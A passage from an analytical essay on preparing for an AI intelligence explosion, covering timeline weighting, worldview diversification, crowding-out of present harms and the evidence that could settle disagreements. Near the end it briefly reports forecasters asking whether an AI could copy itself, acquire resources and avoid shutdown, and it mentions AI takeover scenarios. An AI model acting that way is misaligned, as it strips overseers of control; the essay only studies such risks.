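All this has to happen in advance, because "once an intelligence explosion begins, the window for action may close". That is a good reason to start early on anything that takes years to build, such as an inspection system or a method of verifying treaties. It is a weaker reason to give these measures any particular share of the budget, because the paper doesn't compare them with other uses of the same money and officials' time. Some of the measures also carry risks. Chan and his co-authors point out that a government with the power to slow AI research could use it against every company except a favoured one.

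### Should early scenarios get extra weight?

Anyone preparing for an explosion also has to decide which dates to prepare for. There are two main reasons to give early dates more weight than their probability alone justifies. If an explosion came in 2028, few people would have prepared for it, so each of them would matter more. They would also know roughly what they were dealing with, because the leading companies, the methods and the politicians in office would probably be much the same as now.

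The essay *Timelines to what?* puts numbers on this. It starts from a rough estimate of when the most important decisions about AI will be made, which the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt endorses. It then multiplies each period's share by how much difference one person's work could make then, and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent.

| Period | Share of important decisions | Multiplier | Share after adjustment |
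|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2029 | 15% | 3 | 44% |
| 2029–2032 | 25% | 1 | 24% |
| 2033–2036 | 20% | 1 | 19% |
| After 2036 | 40% | ⅓ | 13% |

The adjustment can change decisions. In the essay's example, someone could spend 2027 and 2028 on a master's degree that would make them 40 per cent more effective in each later year. The degree is worth taking under the unadjusted shares but not under the adjusted ones.

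The multipliers account for nearly all of the effect, and they are little more than guesses. They come from an internal survey that asked a slightly different question and, according to the essay, may be totally wrong. With multipliers of 2 and ½ instead of 3 and ⅓, the period before 2029 would get 32 per cent. If the original multipliers were swapped, so that work on later periods was treated as more effective, it would get only 3 per cent.

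Slower scenarios could well deserve priority over the fastest ones for some kinds of work, because in the fastest there may be little anyone can do. Suppose a project improves the odds of a good outcome by a fifth. If the chance of a good outcome was 50 per cent, it rises to about 54.5 per cent, but if it was only 5 per cent, it rises to about 5.9 per cent. The gain is about five times as large in the first case. Someone who thinks an explosion in 2028 would almost certainly end in disaster therefore has a reason to work on slower scenarios, where success is still possible. The project would also add little in scenarios that will almost certainly go well without help.

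The fullest published analysis is Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a rough research note by MacAskill and Mia Taylor. It compares full automation of AI R&D at the end of 2027, 2035 and 2045, without considering how likely each date is. MacAskill and Taylor argue that the value of preventing an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. They each estimated that this future would be 30 to 50 per cent more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than if it comes in 2027, mainly because a sudden explosion makes it easier for a few people to seize power. They also estimated that it would be more valuable if automation comes in 2035 than in 2045, because they think authoritarian governments, especially China's, would have more influence by 2045.

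On these estimates, work aimed at 2027 has to remove 30 to 50 per cent more of the takeover risk than work aimed at 2035 to be equally valuable. MacAskill and Taylor think researchers and policymakers who already know the subject could plausibly manage this. They doubt funders could, since new projects can't usefully absorb tens of billions of dollars at short notice. Money and expertise can also grow over longer periods. The effective altruism community, which funds much of this work, has grown by 10 to 25 per cent a year, and eight more years at that pace would make it two to six times as large. For work on improving futures in which humanity survives, they tentatively recommend planning for dates around 2045, when they expect a takeover to be less likely.

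MacAskill and Taylor say they could easily have reached a different ranking if they had made their estimates on another day. Their more reliable point is that the best date to plan for depends on what a person can contribute. Someone already advising an AI company can help prepare for 2027, while a student choosing a degree or a diplomat starting on a treaty mostly can't.

Ord recommends planning for a wide range of dates when transformative AI might arrive. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, he argues that anyone confident about the date has to assume that equally well-informed people rarely see things more clearly than they do, although this must happen about half the time. He told Robert Wiblin in an August 2026 interview that his median date was 2038, but that he couldn't rule out transformative AI within nine months. He thinks governments should hedge against an early arrival and build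 institutions and treaties that may take many years.

When work on an explosion competes with work on the other questions, urgent work should usually come first, because people who prepare for an explosion in 2028 and turn out to be wrong can still switch to preparing for later scenarios. The exception is slow work that has to start now.

### Dividing effort among worldviews

The calculations so far put every consideration on one scale. Many disagreements about priority are harder to treat this way because they concern what matters as well as what will happen. One person may count every possible future life, while another gives special weight to people who are suffering now.

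Open Philanthropy adopted worldview diversification to deal with this. A worldview here is a set of debatable beliefs that favours a certain kind of giving. The funder sets a separate budget for each worldview it finds plausible and spends it on the kind of giving that worldview favours.

Suppose that a funder gives an explosion a probability of 2 per cent and is undecided between two worldviews. The stakes of an explosion are a thousand times those of the rival question on the first worldview and five times on the second. If the funder averages the stakes and uses the logarithmic formula, an explosion gets 91 per cent of the money. If the funder instead assigns half the budget to each worldview and applies the formula separately, an explosion gets 95 per cent of the first half and 9 per cent of the second, or 52 per cent overall. Separate budgets thus prevent the worldview with the higher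 stakes from determining almost the whole allocation.

If the first worldview is right, this protection wastes a large part of the funder's money. The division also depends on which worldviews the funder considers and how much it gives each one, and there is no agreed way to choose. Diversification is still a sensible policy for a large funder, since returns diminish within each area and the funder can learn from working in several. It is less useful to someone with only one career, who will usually do better to specialise.

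### Actions that help either way

Some actions are useful whether or not there is an explosion. Suppose that a specialised emergency plan is worth 20 units if an explosion happens and nothing otherwise, while a reporting rule that takes the same effort is worth 5 units with an explosion and 2 without one. The reporting rule is better if the probability of an explosion is below about 12 per cent, so people who put it at 2 per cent and people who put it at 10 per cent can both support the rule. Someone who puts it at 50 per cent should prefer the emergency plan.

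Transparency about AI R&D is the most obvious candidate for effort, because better information would help regulators prepare for an explosion or recognise that none was coming. The researchers Field and colleagues interviewed disagreed about explosive growth and about whether regulators should set red lines, but almost all supported transparency. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, reports that almost all public information about automated research comes from patchy, voluntary disclosures by AI companies. The early transparency laws don't focus on automated research.

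Work on present harms can sometimes serve both purposes too. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that the social and political damage AI already does could make other catastrophes more likely or harder to handle. For example, a country whose citizens no longer trust any source of news might respond badly to a pandemic. The paper proposes ways this could happen but doesn't estimate their likelihood, so it doesn't show that work on present harms is the best way to reduce existential risk.

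### Does talk of superintelligence crowd out present harms?

Many critics think an intelligence explosion already gets too much attention, at the expense of people whom AI is harming now. *How Hype Over AI Superintelligence Could Lead Policy Astray* (O'Shaughnessy, 2023) argued that policymakers have limited time, money and political capital, so a focus on superintelligence can divert them from problems such as privacy and discrimination. O'Shaughnessy's main example was the voluntary commitments that the White House had negotiated with AI companies, which applied only to future models more powerful than any that existed and largely left out products already on sale. He also worried that if leaders treated AI as a national security issue, they would make decisions in forums that exclude civil rights groups and poorer countries.

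Some of O'Shaughnessy's technical doubts have held up poorly. He thought progress might stall for lack of data and computing power, but AI now writes most of the code at the companies that develop it. His point about limited time and money, however, would apply even if an explosion were likely.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested one version of the charge of distraction. They ran three online experiments with a total of 10,800 participants, recruited in 2024 through the survey platform Prolific. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five news headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read no headlines. ChatGPT rewrote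 all the items in the style of the *New York Times* so that differences in style wouldn't affect the results.

The participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes. In the later experiments, they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be. Headlines about existential risk made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms:

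| Rating of immediate harms | Effect of existential-risk headlines | Significant after correction for multiple tests? |
|---|---|---|
| Capability, first experiment (1–5 scale) | +0.18 | Yes |
| Capability, third experiment (1–5 scale) | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood, second experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood, third experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.07 | No |
| Impact, second experiment (1–10 scale) | −0.42 | No, but very close |
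| Impact, third experiment (1–10 scale) | +0.11 | No |

Only the 0.42-point fall supports the critics, and it didn't recur in the larger third experiment. In that experiment, participants in every group also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. The results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people stop caring about bias or misinformation, but they don't show what years of such coverage would do.

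The experiments also can't show how governments and funders divide their money and time. A person can worry more about extinction without worrying less about discrimination, but a legislative committee that spends a morning on superintelligence can't spend the same morning on facial recognition. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly says that Hoes and Gilardi's findings leave open what happens to institutional agendas, funding, expertise and regulators' attention.

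Talk of superintelligence may also increase the total effort devoted to AI. A government might devote 100 units of effort to AI, all of it to present harms. If alarm about an explosion led it to raise the total to 150 and assign 40 to the explosion, present harms would get 110. If it assigned 40 to the explosion but kept the total at 100, they would get 60. Finding out which has happened would require records of budgets, staff and parliamentary time, and these would need careful interpretation. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) questions the claim that fear of extinction increased hype and investment, because the success of ChatGPT could explain both the investment and the fear.

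*Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) replies to a *Nature* editorial that called for an end to talk of an AI doomsday, and asks why people shouldn't care about both kinds of risk. They should, but this doesn't answer O'Shaughnessy, who accepts that policymakers could in theory deal with both but doubts that they will. He would still need to show more than that some money had moved, because any new priority takes resources from something, and the loss is a mistake only if those resources would have done more good where they were.

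### The trouble with "near-term" and "long-term"

The dispute over crowding out often assumes two camps, one concerned with near-term issues and the other with long-term ones. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that this division combines four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones
- whether to study immediate effects or effects far in the future
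- whether to concentrate on well-understood problems or accept speculative ones
- whether to consider harms of every size or give priority to extreme ones

An intelligence explosion shows why timing, capability and strength of evidence should be considered separately. If it came in 2028, it would be soon but involve very advanced systems, and the evidence for it is still speculative. Calling it "long-term" could suggest that the work can wait, but GovAI's paper recommends the opposite.

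The labels also lead people to misread each other. The computer scientist Oren Etzioni once argued against Bostrom's warnings by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, but Bostrom's argument didn't require it to come soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone think the two men really disagreed about how important the risk was and whether anyone could usefully work on it yet. These are the stakes and the tractability in the worked division, so Etzioni needed to dispute one of them rather than the date.

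Prunkl and Whittlestone also worry that questions between the two camps get neglected, especially the lasting effects of ordinary AI systems. For example, biased algorithms might entrench inequality in ways that later generations can't easily reverse, and constant data collection might permanently change what people expect to keep private. Both authors work mainly on such questions, so they have an interest in calling them neglected. Still, a funder with one budget for present harms and another for superintelligence could easily leave these questions out of both.

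## What evidence could settle the disagreement?

Part of the disagreement about an intelligence explosion is over numbers that AI companies already have or could collect. Outside estimates of the self-improvement loop differ widely, mostly because outsiders don't know how much AI adds to the companies' research or what the companies spend on it.

Better records and a few experiments could show within a few years whether AI research is accelerating, and why. They couldn't show whether any acceleration would end in a singularity, or how much the distant future matters.

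### What AI companies could publish

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists data that AI companies could measure and publish. The biggest gaps are in data on the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how research spending is divided, and AI's share of technical advances. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord suggests that governments might also require companies to report their generation times.

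| Data | What they would help to estimate | What they would leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power used to train models since 2024 | How fast algorithmic efficiency is growing | Whether it would keep growing without more chips |
| Spending on staff, data, experiments and running AI systems | How fast research effort is growing | Whether the company divides its money well |
| AI's share of technical advances | How much AI adds to research | Whether people would soon have made the same advances |
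| Generation times for pretraining and reinforcement learning | How soon one improvement can contribute to the next | How much shorter the rounds can get |

The spending figures matter because research effort grows at the average of its inputs' growth rates, weighted by the company's spending on each. Suppose staff and experimental computing power triple in a year, while the computing power that runs AI researchers grows a hundredfold. Research effort then grows about 3.1-fold if running AI takes 1 per cent of the budget, and sixfold if it takes 20 per cent. If efficiency also triples that year, r would be 0.97 at the lower share and 0.61 at the higher. An r of 0.61 would cut Cunningham's estimate of the loop's strength from 0.56 to 0.34.

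But a higher share would also suggest that extra capability adds more to research. Without the figures, outsiders can't tell whether their estimates are too high or too low.

This way of calculating r also assumes steady growth. Cunningham and his co-authors don't expect growth to stay steady if self-improvement takes off, so the estimate would be least reliable then, which is also when governments would most need it.

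Historical records can't show what would happen if the supply of chips stopped growing, either. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that the efficiency of pretraining has risen about 2.5-fold a year for the largest models but only 1.5-fold for small ones. Perhaps better algorithms help mainly when a company has more computing power.

In an extreme version of this idea, capability equals computing power multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, but efficiency above the level of computing power adds nothing. With 100 units of computing power, raising efficiency from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising efficiency further to 1,000 adds nothing without more chips. If AI worked this way, automated research with a fixed supply of chips would soon stall.

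But researchers may have found algorithms that suit large models because they expected to train large models. If they had no prospect of more chips, they might look for algorithms that suit small models. Someone would have to try working under that limit to find out.

### Measuring how much AI contributes

Cunningham and his co-authors report a test that shows more clearly than Anthropic's index how well AI does research. In the test, Anthropic compared its models' research decisions with those of human researchers. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview did better than the humans 64 per cent of the time, up from 50 per cent for Claude models released in 2025. This bears on whether AI has research judgement or only technical skill, though a company that chooses its own test questions can make its models look good.

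METR's NanoGPT experiment suggests another measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the amount of spending below which AI agents achieve more improvement than people for the same money, and above which they achieve less. If the horizon rose from thousands of dollars to millions over several generations of models, it would be good evidence that AI labour can keep making progress after the easy ideas run out. A company would have to repeat the test on several large problems, since success at speeding up one small model may not carry over to the rest of AI research.

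Giving independent investigators access would make all these figures more credible, but Anthropic's cuts to METR's report show how little the investigators may be able to publish. GovAI's proposal for auditors inside the companies would work better if the auditors could publish a few agreed figures, defined the same way for every company.

The figures companies report should include generation times, not just doubling times. Suppose every round of improvement takes four months, and successive rounds multiply capability by 2, 4 and 16. The doubling time falls from four months to two and then to one, even though each round still takes four months. An outsider who saw only the doubling times might think the company was removing the delays that rule out singular growth.

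### Experiments inside the companies

A randomised experiment could test whether shortages of computing power would hold back automated research. Cunningham and his co-authors propose that companies give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and of computing power for experiments. Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill had also called for experiments in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025).

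Suppose a team makes progress 60 per cent faster when its researchers and computing power both double. If doubling only the researchers speeds progress up by 50 per cent, extra researchers can largely substitute for extra chips. If it speeds progress up by only 5 per cent, a company that added AI researchers without adding chips would gain little.

The experiment would be expensive, though companies could reduce the cost by giving the teams extra AI labour instead of extra people. A still cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be weak evidence, because programmers have misjudged even the effect of AI on their own speed, and few managers have seen their staff double while everything else stayed the same.

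Even a perfect version of the experiment would cover only a small part of the range that matters, and extra researchers may become less useful as the workforce grows. We would therefore learn more about the beginning of an explosion than about its later stages.

Cunningham and his co-authors would also like a randomised trial of how much extra AI capability raises researchers' productivity, the weakest input in their estimate. One version would give some researchers an older model and others a model that scored five points higher on the Epoch index. If each point raised productivity by 15 per cent, the threshold for self-sustaining acceleration, the group with the newer model would be about twice as productive. At 9 per cent a point, which matches the engineers' reports, it would be about 1.5 times as productive. Fewer people should refuse to take part than in METR's trials, because both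 groups would have AI. The trial would still measure only people's productivity, not total research effort.

### Why no measurement can reveal a singularity

Ord shows that measuring returns over a finite period cannot confirm or rule out singular growth without strong assumptions about the equation that growth follows. The pace could change later, with slow progress becoming much faster or fast progress giving way to a long slowdown.

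Rising growth rates aren't enough to show that a singularity is coming either. Suppose some measure of intelligence grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next, then 30 per cent, and so on. After a year it is about 310 times its starting level. This growth is faster than any exponential, but the measure remains finite however long the pattern lasts.

Measurement error would be a problem even if people knew the form of the equation. Suppose the first doubling of algorithmic efficiency takes six months, and the growth exponent p is either 1.05 or 0.95. If p is 1.05, efficiency reaches infinity in a little under fifteen years, but if p is 0.95, it never does. Yet after three doublings, the two paths are only about five weeks apart, a difference that a single delayed training run could hide.

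The same example shows why the question matters less than it seems. If two paths are five weeks apart after eighteen months, a government should make much the same plans for both. Ord still counts measurements of p as evidence, with values above 1 in favour of an explosion and values below 1 against it. He also recommends examining how p has changed, and how far and how fast companies could shorten their generation times.

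### The same progress on different scales

Testing for acceleration requires choosing a measure, and the choice can determine the answer. For example, an AI system that carries out long tasks step by step might improve by one percentage point a year.

| Year | Steps done correctly | Average number of steps per mistake |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96% | 25 |
| 2 | 97% | 33 |
| 3 | 98% | 50 |
| 4 | 99% | 100 |
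| 5 | 100% | No limit |

Both columns describe the same system's progress. The share of correct steps rises linearly, while the number of steps per mistake accelerates and reaches infinity in the fifth year.

Ord warns that METR's time horizon, one of the most widely used measures of AI progress, behaves somewhat like the right-hand column. A system's time horizon is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. It could become infinite if a system simply stopped making mistakes on the kinds of task in the test. In practice, METR would be unable to measure it long before then, because its tasks take people sixteen hours at most.

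Taking the logarithm of a quantity can't remove a singularity, but it can turn faster-than-exponential growth into exponential growth, as it does with a double exponential. Two people could therefore accept every measurement and still disagree about whether progress was faster than exponential, if one measured progress by the quantity itself and the other by its logarithm.

The best way around this is to measure the resources needed to reach a fixed result. For example, the time needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, a language model from 2019, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026 because of better algorithms. That is about 2.5-fold a year, and calculating it doesn't require deciding how much intelligence a point represents. But GPT-2 is tiny by present standards, so companies would have to track several results, including some near the frontier, to find out whether efficiency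 was rising at a similar rate for large models.

### What the next few doublings could show

Measurements of this kind could test whether AI research accelerates over the next few doublings of efficiency. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles about every 7.6 months, so three doublings would take about two years. A company can also shorten its doubling times by hiring more people and buying more chips, so researchers would have to use the spending data to separate the effect of that growth from the effect of AI.

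Some forecasters have already made predictions that can be checked against this evidence. In a METR pilot study from August 2025, experts gave a median probability of 20 per cent that effective computing power would be growing three times as fast by 2029. Superforecasters gave it 8 per cent. If the acceleration happens, the experts will have given the actual outcome 2.5 times the probability that the superforecasters did. If it doesn't, the superforecasters will have given the actual outcome only 1.15 times the probability that the experts did (0.92/0.80). A single forecast of an unlikely event therefore can't do much to vindicate the sceptics, who would need to make many such forecasts and be right about most of them.

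### When opponents work together

Evidence settles a dispute only if people change their minds when they see it. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes the Forecasting Research Institute's attempt to find out what would change the minds of people who disagree about AI. In April and May 2023, the institute brought together eleven people who were sceptical about the risk of an AI catastrophe and eleven who were concerned about it. Nine of the sceptics were superforecasters and two were domain experts. The concerned participants were all domain experts, recommended by staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the study, and by others in the effective altruism community.

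The participants read each other's arguments, discussed them and made forecasts over eight weeks. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant spent 31. The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as human extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years.

| Group | Median probability before | Median probability after |
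|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | 0.10% | 0.12% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% |

Many participants didn't attribute even these small changes to the discussions. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three said they did so because policymakers and the public had paid more attention to AI risk since GPT-4's release.

Both groups gave a probability of about 90 per cent that by 2100 AI would exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95 per cent of economically relevant domains. Rosenberg and colleagues found that the groups differed over how long AI would take to go far beyond people in every relevant domain, how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society would respond. The median concerned participant expected AI to replace people as the main force shaping the future by 2045, and the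 median sceptic by 2450.

The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance, and the concerned group a 40 per cent chance, that AI would cause at least one very bad outcome, such as extinction or the loss of half the population, within the next thousand years. Much of their disagreement about this century was therefore about timing. Evidence on the speed of AI progress is thus more relevant than the study's main question suggests, although the participants weren't specifically asked to forecast an intelligence explosion.

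The participants also looked for questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would change their forecasts. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that an AI system could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down without human help. They expected the answer to narrow the gap between a typical pair of opponents from 22.7 percentage points to 21.48, or by about 5 per cent. Near-term economic effects and progress in many AI capabilities, both common topics in public debate, didn't seem likely to bring the groups much closer.

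The small movement doesn't show that either group was unreasonable. The participants could summarise each other's arguments well, so misunderstanding probably wasn't the main problem. Rosenberg and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to broader assumptions. The sceptics expected the world to change slowly and distrusted long chains of theoretical reasoning. The concerned participants trusted such reasoning more, and pointed out that more intelligent species have often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. More debate of the same kind is unlikely to change these assumptions. Demonstrations of dangerous capabilities could, and the sceptics said these would move them more than theory had.

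Scientists in other fields also don't always change their minds after working with an opponent. In a survey described in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34 per cent of those who had done so reported a change of belief, 24 per cent reported no change, and 41 per cent gave a more complicated answer, often that the work had refined both theories.

People may also learn things that a single probability doesn't capture. CSET's *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk* illustrates this with a die that has a star on one side and might have stars on three others. The chance of rolling a star is at least one in six and could be as high as four in six. If one of the uncertain sides turns out to be blank, the upper figure falls to three in six and the lower one stays the same. Similarly, a sceptic who learned that experiments were not a bottleneck might still put the chance of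 an intelligence explosion at 2 per cent, but would have one less reason to rule out a much higher figure.

### A threshold agreed in advance

People learn more from a test if they agree beforehand on what each result would mean. Suppose Ana and Ben, with their credences of 2 and 70 per cent, agree on a threshold that is met if, by the end of 2029, independent auditors find three consecutive doublings of algorithmic efficiency that each took at most four-fifths as long as the one before, after allowing for extra staff and chips. If the doubling before these three took 7.6 months, they could take at most about 6.1, 4.9 and 3.9 months.

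Ana and Ben also agree that AI research would have a 60 per cent chance of meeting the threshold if an intelligence explosion is coming, and a 5 per cent chance if one isn't. These numbers are invented, but they determine how much each person should revise their estimate of the chance of an explosion after seeing the result.

| Person | Probability now | If research meets the threshold | If it misses the threshold |
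|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 2% | 20% | 0.9% |
| Ben | 70% | 97% | 50% |

One surprising result can change people's minds a great deal without bringing them closer together. If research meets the threshold, Ana will think an explosion ten times as likely as before, but the gap between her estimate and Ben's will grow from 68 percentage points to 77. A second, independent test with the same result would raise her estimate to 75 per cent and Ben's to nearly 100.

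The evidence can also change how Ana and Ben divide their effort between the two questions. Assuming that returns to effort are logarithmic and that an intelligence explosion has five times the stakes of the rival question, Ana would raise the explosion's share of her effort from 9 per cent to about half if research met the threshold. Ben would lower its share of his from 78 per cent to 71 if research missed the threshold.

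Writing the numbers down in advance would also reveal disagreements. If Ana thought that ordinary progress had a 40 per cent chance of meeting the threshold, a success would raise her probability only from 2 to 3 per cent. Ben could then dispute her estimate, and they could check how often efficiency has sped up in the past before either had a result to defend.

### Disagreements that data can't resolve

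Some of the remaining disagreement is about how far ahead people can forecast. Fisher and Severini describe a strong form of scepticism, held by the philosopher Margaret Boden among others, that people can't make meaningful long-run predictions about technology or shouldn't give them priority. A sceptic of this kind could accept that AI research sped up until 2029 and still refuse to conclude anything about 2100. They could be right, since an acceleration can stop, but they would have much less reason to ignore what might happen in 2030.

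Other disagreements would remain even if everyone agreed on the probability and speed of an explosion. Suppose Ana and Ben both put the probability at 20 per cent but disagree about the stakes. Ana cares mainly about people alive now and the next few generations, and puts the stakes of an explosion at five times those of the rival question. Ben counts every possible future life and puts them at a thousand times. By the same formula, Ana should want half of all effort to go to the explosion, and Ben more than 99 per cent.

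Evidence could change parts of those estimates of the stakes. Engineers might learn whether an institution could preserve its values for a million years, and astronomers might learn more about how far civilisation could spread. But no experiment can show whether a happy life that never begins is a loss, or whether a tiny chance of an enormous benefit is worth more than a smaller one that is guaranteed.
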